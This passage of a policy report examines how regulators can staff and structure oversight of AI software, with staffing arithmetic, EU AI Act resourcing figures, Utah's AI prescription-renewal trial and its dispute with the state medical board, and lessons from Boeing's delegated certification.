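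Later funding has largely gone towards serving companies faster. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025), a government unit that tries to remove regulatory barriers, lists skills among those barriers. In 2025 it awarded £3.6 million through an AI Capability Fund, which helps regulators adopt tools such as AI to speed up approvals. Of this, £800,000 went to the DRCF, a forum of the communications, competition, data protection and financial regulators, to build a digital library of their rules for innovators (DRCF, 2025). The forum's new innovation hub is also for industry. These services may well be useful, but the hub the Turing researchers proposed was meant to strengthen the regulators themselves.

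In January 2026, UK ministers asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year (DSIT and DBT, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, 2026). Ministers asked the aviation regulator for approval processes that can handle products that companies update after approval. That is a good request, and the regulator will need people who can test the updates to meet it.

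Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employed about 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical jobs. It has no regulatory powers, and a specialist in whether a model could help someone build a weapon may not be the right person to inspect a benefits program.

The US federal agency NTIA reported that regulators' tools and capacities had not kept pace with AI. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) quotes a researcher who found that many agencies lacked both the technical ability to audit software and the authority to make companies keep and hand over data, code and models. Training alone would not help those agencies much, because even skilled inspectors would still need access to that material.

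### What European law demands, and who has been hired

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires member states to give their AI authorities adequate money, equipment and people. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, each authority needs a "sufficient number of personnel permanently available" whose expertise includes an in-depth understanding of:

- AI technologies, data and computing
- the protection of personal data
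- cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- risks to health and safety
- existing standards and legal requirements.

Member states must reassess these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate. The article sets no minimum number of staff and requires no examination. A government could therefore employ very few people and still claim to comply, although the words "permanently available" make it hard to rely on consultants alone.

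The number of authorities makes this demand harder to meet. The law firm CMS counted roughly 2,000 bodies in the EU with a role in policing AI products (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*), since many existing product regulators take on AI within their own field. Giving each body one technical specialist would take 2,000 recruits, and one person could hardly cover the whole list.

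| Authority | Staff for AI supervision | Date |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's unit for evaluating the most advanced models | 36 | July 2026 |
| Four German federal agencies | About 59 new specialist posts planned | March 2026 |
| Spain's AI supervision agency | 55 expected | Early 2026 |
| Ireland's AI Office | A skeleton staff, with no chief executive yet | May 2026 |
| Denmark's national supervisor | Not yet named | August 2026 |

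The German figure comes from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that put the AI Act into effect there. The bill assigns 33.2 of the specialist posts to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which would also get 9.8 support posts. At the start of 2026, about 34 of the agency's roughly 3,000 full-time equivalents were enforcing the rules on AI and online platforms combined. Bitkom, the German technology industry's association, thinks just over 60 extra people can manage only if the authorities use AI extensively.

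Spain created its agency early, but La Voz de Ibiza had reported that 80 employees were expected by 2025, and the agency, AESIA (2025), expected 55 in early 2026. The Irish description comes from the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had no supervisor to receive complaints when new rules took effect in August, although member states should have named their authorities a year earlier. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries in March 2026.

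The Commission's own unit gained powers on 2 August to demand documents from the developers of advanced models, evaluate the models and seek fines of up to 3% of global turnover. It began enforcement with 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030. AI Founders (2026) predicts in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* that until then enforcement will depend on complaints. The Commission was still facing criticism over resources in October (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

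It is too early to conclude from these numbers that supervision has failed, because the EU has postponed most duties on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. But understaffed regulators tend to have little time for investigations they start themselves. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says its compulsory work, much of it responding to others, leaves too little capacity for them. An authority in that position will mostly miss faults that nobody complains about, such as a missing drug warning.

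### Hiring, borrowing and buying expertise

An authority can hire specialists, borrow them from another employer, share them with other regulators, consult a panel of academics or pay a contractor.

| Option | Pay | Speed | Independence | Loss of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hiring | Limited by public pay scales | Often several months | Good, unless staff hope to join a regulated company | High where companies want the same skills |
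| Secondment | The home employer may pay part | Quick once both employers agree | Poor if the home employer is a regulated company | Certain, but on a known date |
| Shared specialists | One salary serves several regulators | Quick once the team exists, unless there is a queue | Good | One resignation affects every regulator |
| Academic panel | Modest fees | Slow for urgent cases | Good if members disclose industry funding | Low, but members have other jobs |
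| Contractors | High daily rates | Quick if a contract is in place | Depends on their other clients | Knowledge leaves when the contract ends |

The EU's AI Office shows how hard permanent hiring can be. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office faced pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people left for the UK's AI Security Institute, which can pay above the usual civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

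Most regulators can avoid competing for those people. Someone who checks whether a prescription program handles old kidney tests correctly needs to know statistics, databases and some medicine, but doesn't need to know how to build a frontier model. Public salaries still make hiring harder. On a panel reported by Andrews (2024) in *IAPP GPS 2024*, a board member of Italy's data protection authority said it lacked money, skills and people and could not match private salaries. A French commissioner on the panel was more confident, because the French authority had already handled cases on facial recognition and other smart technology. A regulator can build expertise through its own casework if the staff who did the work stay.

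Staff can also favour a future employer before they leave the regulator. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A regulator could reduce this risk by having a second person check important approvals and by barring staff from joining a company for a year after they have assessed its product. The ban will deter some candidates, so the regulator may have to offer higher salaries.

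Sharing specialists is the most promising option for small authorities. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (2026) now has a competence centre that helps other authorities with complex decisions, while existing regulators, such as the financial supervisor, still oversee their own fields. France already had a similar team, PEReN, which provides data scientists to regulators of digital platforms. A shared specialist won't know each field well, so a medical authority would still need its own clinician to work with the shared engineer.

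The German bill also lets authorities call on experts from the EU's scientific panel. A panel like this is better suited to general questions, such as whether a testing method is sound, than to a suspected fault that must be assessed within days. For urgent work, an authority could keep a contractor on call after checking its other clients for conflicts of interest. At least one permanent employee has to understand the contractor's reports well enough to reject a flawed one.

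### How many people five systems need

Suppose a state authorises five software systems, each making 5,000 decisions a month. The regulator reads a 10% sample, and a qualified reviewer needs six minutes for each case:

5 × 5,000 × 0.10 × 6 minutes = 15,000 minutes, or 250 hours a month

After leave, training and meetings, a full-time employee might have 125 hours a month for this work, so the reading alone takes two people. The 125 hours and the figures below are assumptions, which a regulator could replace with numbers from its own records after a few months.

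| Monthly work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 2,500 decisions | 250 |
| Re-running tests after updates, 16 hours per system | 80 |
| Checking logs and drift, 8 hours per system | 40 |
| Following up complaints and incidents | 60 |
| Writing reports and answering operators, 6 hours per system | 30 |
| Total | 460 |

The total comes to about 3.7 full-time people. The German bill budgets roughly €111,000 a year in direct staff costs for each specialist post at the Bundesnetzagentur. At that rate, the team would cost about €408,000 a year. The five systems make 300,000 decisions a year, so a fee of about €1.36 per decision would cover this. The team also needs at least two kinds of specialist, since a clinician who can judge a renewal probably can't re-run the tests, and someone has to cover for each of them during holidays.

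The estimate depends most on reading time. At three minutes a case the reading takes 125 hours, and at 12 minutes it takes 500. The regulator could also let operators pay for the first reading, as Utah does, and re-read a tenth of their sample itself. That would take only 25 hours a month, but the regulator would have to make sure the operators had not chosen the sample or steered their reviewers.

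A fixed percentage becomes wasteful as the systems grow. If each system made 50,000 decisions a month, reviewing a 10% sample would take 2,500 hours a month, or 20 people. Reviewing a random sample of 500 decisions per system would still take 250 hours and would estimate the overall error rate almost as precisely as before. If the error rate were 2%, the estimate would usually be within about 1.2 percentage points of it. The regulator would be more likely to miss a rare fault than with a 10% sample, so it should use some of the hours it saves for targeted searches.

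### Whether AI can help the overseers

Some supervisors think they will have to use AI themselves. Lorenzo Cotino, the head of Spain's data protection agency, argued that supervision will have to be automated even though AI requires more human control, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). By 2022, Britain's competition authority had built machine-learning tools to look for breaches of consumer law online. The program that helped people check default judgments in debt cases suggests that AI can also help overseers with individual files.

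Judging whether a safety plan is good is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming in the meantime, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a model's general ability carries over to this kind of judgment.

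The test is only indirect evidence about regulators' work. The models compared research ideas, which even experts often disagree about. An inspector usually asks narrower questions with checkable answers, such as whether the program renewed warfarin for a patient on a certain antibiotic. A model might do badly at comparing research ideas and very well on those questions. But the results are a good reason not to let a model decide whether a company's safety case is convincing.

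A regulator could use AI to select which decisions people read. Suppose the five systems make 250 errors among their 25,000 monthly decisions. A 10% random sample would contain about 25 of those errors and take 250 hours to read. Suppose instead that an AI assistant read all 25,000 decisions, caught 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of the correct decisions. It would flag about 400 decisions, which people could read in 40 hours, and they would find 150 errors.

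The other 100 errors might all be of one kind that the assistant can't detect. This is especially likely if the assistant and the inspected software use the same language model, since both may make the same mistake about a drug. The regulator should therefore choose a different model and have people read a random sample of the decisions that the assistant did not flag. A sample of 500 would take another 50 hours to read and have about an 87% chance of including at least one missed error. The regulator should also test the assistant with planted faults, as an inspector would test a human reviewer, and repeat the test whenever the assistant's version changes.

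## Choosing which institution oversees the software

Reviewers who read decisions and engineers who re-run tests need an institution with the power to act on what they find. By June 2026, four American states had passed laws allowing regulatory sandboxes for health-care AI, and seven more were considering them. Sherman noted that the question in each state is "who is the gatekeeper?" Utah gave that role to its AI office, and the state's medical board objected.

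### Five designs

A legislature can add a technical unit to an existing regulator, create a licensing board for software, set up a central AI agency, let several regulators share a technical hub, or delegate the checks to industry or third-party evaluators.

| Design | Subject knowledge | Technical knowledge | Independence | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside the existing regulator | Strong | Thin in a small regulator | Better from technology firms than from the profession | Quick once staffed, because the powers exist | High if every regulator needs one |
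| New board for software | Depends on appointments | Depends on appointments | Depends on who can remove members | Slow to set up | High, with a new staff to fund |
| Central AI agency | Weak in any one field | Strong | At risk if it must also promote the industry | Quick on general questions, slower on specialised ones | Moderate |
| Shared hub | Comes from the regulators it serves | Strong | Good if it has no product to promote | Quick unless there is a queue | Low for each regulator |
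| Delegated checks | Varies | Usually strong | Weak if the company picks and pays the checker | Usually the fastest | Low for the state, since companies pay |

Existing regulators know their field and can already punish people in it, but many have barely started to address software. Sherman reviewed the public minutes of 63 medical and osteopathic boards and found that only 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023.

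Small regulators also have too little technical work to justify hiring their own engineers. In the earlier staffing estimate, re-running tests and checking logs took 24 hours a month for each system. Eight regulators with one system each would need 192 hours a month, which is about the work of one and a half people. If each regulator hired two engineers so that one could cover for the other, the state would employ 16, while a hub could do the same work with three.

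A hub can't withdraw permission, though, and a regulator may ignore findings it dislikes. The regulator should therefore have to publish the hub's report and its own reply.

### Utah's trial and the medical board's objection

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) places the state's AI office in the Department of Commerce, whose executive director appoints the office's head. The head of the licensing division must also sign any agreement on prescriptions. Because that division belongs to the same department, the second signature adds legal authority but not much independence.

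Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its agreement with Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it on 6 January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical licensing board, said he and his colleagues learned of the trial from news reports of its launch. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story, Smith summed up the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it", but stressed that this was his personal view.

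Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, eight doctors and three physician assistants, then asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one can stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They wanted medical professionals to review all such proposals before launch.

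The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that the legislature had told the AI office to run such trials and that the board's role was advisory. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and a doctor was still approving every renewal. The department also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting, which it considered contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law.

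The department had the better argument on suspension, because a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The board was right about consultation. The state could have shown it the plan during the more than two months between signing the agreement and announcing it. The agreement provided for sharing performance benchmarks with the board, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, yet the board had not known about the trial.

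The board's letter is dated 20 April, the date also given in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* and by Public Citizen (2026), and the state replied on 21 April. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, also put the board's call in April, but the Associated Press described a March letter. Both reports mention 11 members, so they almost certainly describe the same letter. The March date probably comes from the board's meeting on 19 March. Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) list Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, as a guest, and the department says he explained the trial to the board there.

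The accounts of who supervises the trial are also compatible. The Associated Press reported that a panel of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees it. The AI office says outside clinicians review proposals, but they are advisers, and the people who run the programme are not doctors. The department's reply did not name the clinicians who reviewed Doctronic's plan, so the board could not tell from it whether any of them had the right specialty.

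### What changed afterwards

On 21 May the Utah Medical Board voted unanimously in a public meeting to ratify the letter, which dealt with the procedural objection. The board's two public members had not signed it. Both explained why at the meeting, but the minutes don't record their reasons.

The Utah Medical Board held a special session on AI on 18 June. Representatives of the Federation of State Medical Boards said their guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician, and that the federation had no guidance for software acting alone. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. Smith asked the department whether the board had the authority to propose a working group. In published slides, the State of Utah lists the lack of a defined pathway for board review as one of the regulatory gaps.

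The working group now meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and the board's next agenda after July included an update from the group (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026). In its slides for the board, the State of Utah had asked for help with about 40 proposals. In October the state announced more trials and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The office now calls its exchange with the board "a feature of the arrangement rather than a problem with it".

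According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft law of November 2026 would leave the decision to the AI office and the agency that regulates the activity, so the board would still have no vote.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, thinks the AI office should defer to the board on medical practice and patient safety. In July, the group and ten other organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to promote the same principle nationally. The principle is sound for clinical questions, such as which drugs are too dangerous to renew without a blood test, but weaker for deciding whether 250 cases are enough to justify lighter supervision, which is mainly a statistical question.

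A power to delay would suit the board better than a veto. The AI office could send the board each proposal 60 days before signing and answer its objections in writing. If the board still objected, doctors would still have to approve each output until an independent clinician and a statistician had examined the dispute. The company could run its trial in the meantime, and no patient would receive an unreviewed prescription.

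### Where state permission meets the FDA

Utah can relax only its own rules. The AI office says its agreements don't interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts told the Associated Press that it falls under the FDA's authority. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

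The FDA's signal that it would not intervene is much weaker than a clearance. The agency could change its mind after thousands of patients have come to rely on the service. If each government treats the product as mainly the other's concern, both may fail to ask for the evidence that a device maker would normally submit.

One of the four long-term models in the State of Utah's slides divides oversight sensibly. The FDA would evaluate how the developer trained the software, the state would monitor a supervised "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement afterwards. This way, the FDA would examine the product once for the whole country, and the state would check how local clinics used it. Congress could disrupt this plan, because some federal proposals would restrict state regulation of AI, and medical boards get their authority from state law.

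### The board in the Cicero Institute's bill

The Cicero Institute would create a separate body for clinical AI, the Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice. It would have nine voting members:

- four licensed health-care providers with at least five years in practice
- one member of the public
- four members with expertise in a field such as AI, health technology, ethics, patient safety or health administration.

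The mix of members is reasonable on paper, but all four expert seats could go to people from technology companies, and the membership clause does not bar anyone who owns shares in a company seeking a licence. Members would serve staggered four-year terms, which the bill presents partly as a protection against capture. But the governor could remove any of them at any time without giving a reason, so a member could lose the seat for annoying the governor or the governor's donors.

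The bill's text makes the board advisory and gives the director of the state's licensing division the final say on licences and discipline. The bill's summary emphasises the board's greater power over general rules. The director can't adopt a rule that materially restricts the software's scope of practice, or adds a significant barrier to entering the market, unless two-thirds of the board's voting members approve. The director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

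A restriction needs the votes of two-thirds of the board's nine members, or six, so any four members can block one. Five members are enough to hold a meeting, but they could not approve a restriction even if they all agreed. A rule that loosened the limits would not need a board vote. Suppose hospitals report that several companies' programs miss the same drug interaction. The director could suspend each company's licence separately, but a general rule requiring every program to check for the interaction might need six votes.

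The institute defends the two-thirds vote as a way to prevent "professional turf wars". That worry is legitimate, but the vote also blocks restrictions that have nothing to do with protecting doctors' incomes. It would be fairer to require the same majority to tighten the rules as to loosen them.

The deadlines add to the pressure. The director has 30 days to say what is missing from an application. If the director says nothing, the application counts as complete. The state can still ask for missing information later, but if the company supplies it within ten days, the state can't refuse the application solely because that information was missing. Once the application counts as complete, the state has 90 days to decide, and if it misses that deadline, the company can claim a temporary licence.

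Suppose a state receives 40 applications at once, about as many as Utah's office had waiting, and each takes 100 hours to review. An employee with 125 hours a month for this work can review five in four months, so a team of four would finish 20. The other 20 companies could start treating patients under temporary licences before anyone had finished reviewing their software. Applicants need protection from a regulator that never answers. Refunding the fee and making the director explain the delay to the legislature would give them some protection without putting patients at risk.

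### Professions protecting their income and firms capturing regulators

Professions have used licensing boards to keep out cheaper competitors. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, sent warning letters to people who whitened teeth without a dental licence. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can be sued under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. A medical board that ordered an AI company to stop renewing prescriptions could face an antitrust challenge too, which is a good reason to leave the final decision to a state official.

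Utah's letter fits this worry to some extent, since everyone who signed it was a clinician. The signers also described a more careful renewal than many patients get from a hurried doctor. But this doesn't show that the members were protecting their income, because clinicians are most likely to know how a renewal can go wrong, and the two public members were present when the board ratified the letter without dissent.

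Technology firms can gain influence too. The three objectives of Utah's AI office include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and the office may be reluctant to end a trial that it announced as a success. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar conflict. Congress removed the agency's duty to promote air travel in 1996, after a crash in Florida raised doubts about how it balanced that duty with safety.

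Utah's partial list of health-care advisers to its AI office has 12 people. Most are clinicians or researchers, but the list also includes a partner in a venture-capital firm and the chief executive of Vega Health. People who build and fund products often understand them best, so excluding them all would waste expertise. The office should publish their financial interests and keep them away from proposals that could affect those interests.

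One safeguard is to make both sides state in advance what evidence would change their minds. The medical board could name the results that would make it accept renewals without a doctor, and the AI office could name those that would make it stop the trial. If either refuses, legislators have a reason to give its advice less weight.

### How delegated certification failed at Boeing

For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that taking all the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. By late 2016, Boeing was handling 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

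The arrangement depended on those employees telling the FAA about problems. In a 2012 simulator session, the flight-control function that later contributed to both crashes activated wrongly, and a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot called the outcome catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that four employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. Boeing continued to assume in its safety assessment that pilots would respond within a few seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

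Boeing also made the function more powerful during development. The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know it could now operate at low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf.
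- Those employees may contact the FAA directly, and the company may not interfere with their work.
- Before delegating a decision about a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without the pilot's command.

The law helped, but it did not remove the conflict of interest. An expert panel that the law created reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the management of these employees. The panel found that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

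Utah's evaluators are outside organisations, which avoids the worst of Boeing's problem, that the checkers worked for the company they were checking. They could still come under pressure if a few AI companies provided most of their income. The state can safely let them run 10,000 test cases and report every result. But the state itself should decide how serious each kind of error is, because Boeing's mistake about severity determined how closely anyone looked at the rest. For prescriptions, state clinicians would decide whether missing an interaction with warfarin is a minor fault or a reason to stop the trial.

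### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The European Union combines several of the five designs. Each country names at least one market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI systems in use, and another authority that approves private testing organisations. Existing regulators remain responsible for their own sectors, so financial supervisors generally oversee banks' AI and medical-device authorities oversee software in devices. Data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that many products use.

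Private testing organisations, known as notified bodies, check AI in many medical devices before sale. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, can assess their own products. Self-assessment is cheaper than outside testing but makes later inspection more important.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts X-ray reports using another company's language model. A notified body examines the program as a medical device, and the national device authority investigates if the program misses tumours. If the language model seems to be the cause and the authority can't get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. Each body does work it understands, but the patient may not know which one to contact, and the investigation could stall while one authority waits for another.

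The duties take effect in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed the two sets of rules for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the requirement for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including many on transparency, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
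| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in products already subject to safety law, such as medical devices |

Europe divides oversight among many separate authorities, which keeps subject knowledge where it already exists but spreads out technical staff. A smaller jurisdiction could divide the work the same way but put most of its engineers in one shared team.

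### A decision procedure for a legislature

A legislature could choose an institution by working through these steps:

1. Find out who regulates the decision when a person makes it. If that regulator can investigate and punish, let it decide whether the software may operate. If nobody regulates the decision, as with some tenant-screening programs, give the job to a central agency. Create a new licensing board only if the software's work crosses so many professions that no existing regulator could reasonably lead.
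2. Estimate the technical work. At 24 hours a month for each system, about ten systems would keep two engineers busy, and the regulator can have its own unit. With fewer systems, it should use a shared hub.
3. Decide what to delegate. Outside evaluators can run tests and read logs, but the regulator should choose the evaluator, set the pass mark and judge how serious each error is.
4. Give the professional board early access to each proposal and the power to delay unsupervised use, with a written public answer to its objections.
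5. Protect whoever decides. Members need fixed terms, removal only for misconduct or incapacity, and published financial interests. Neither practitioners nor the software industry should hold a majority, and tightening a rule should take the same vote as loosening it.
6. Set a deadline that the staff can meet, and do not let a missed deadline become a licence.
7. Get the national regulator's position in writing before the first patient or claimant is affected.

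In a hypothetical state with three prescription programs, the medical licensing division would decide whether each may operate, because it already regulates prescribing. The technical work would take 72 hours a month, too little to occupy two engineers, so the division would borrow them from a hub. Outside evaluators would run the test cases, and the medical board would have 60 days to comment before the state signed an agreement. The state would also ask the FDA whether it considers each program a device, and would continue to require a doctor to approve every prescription until the FDA answered.
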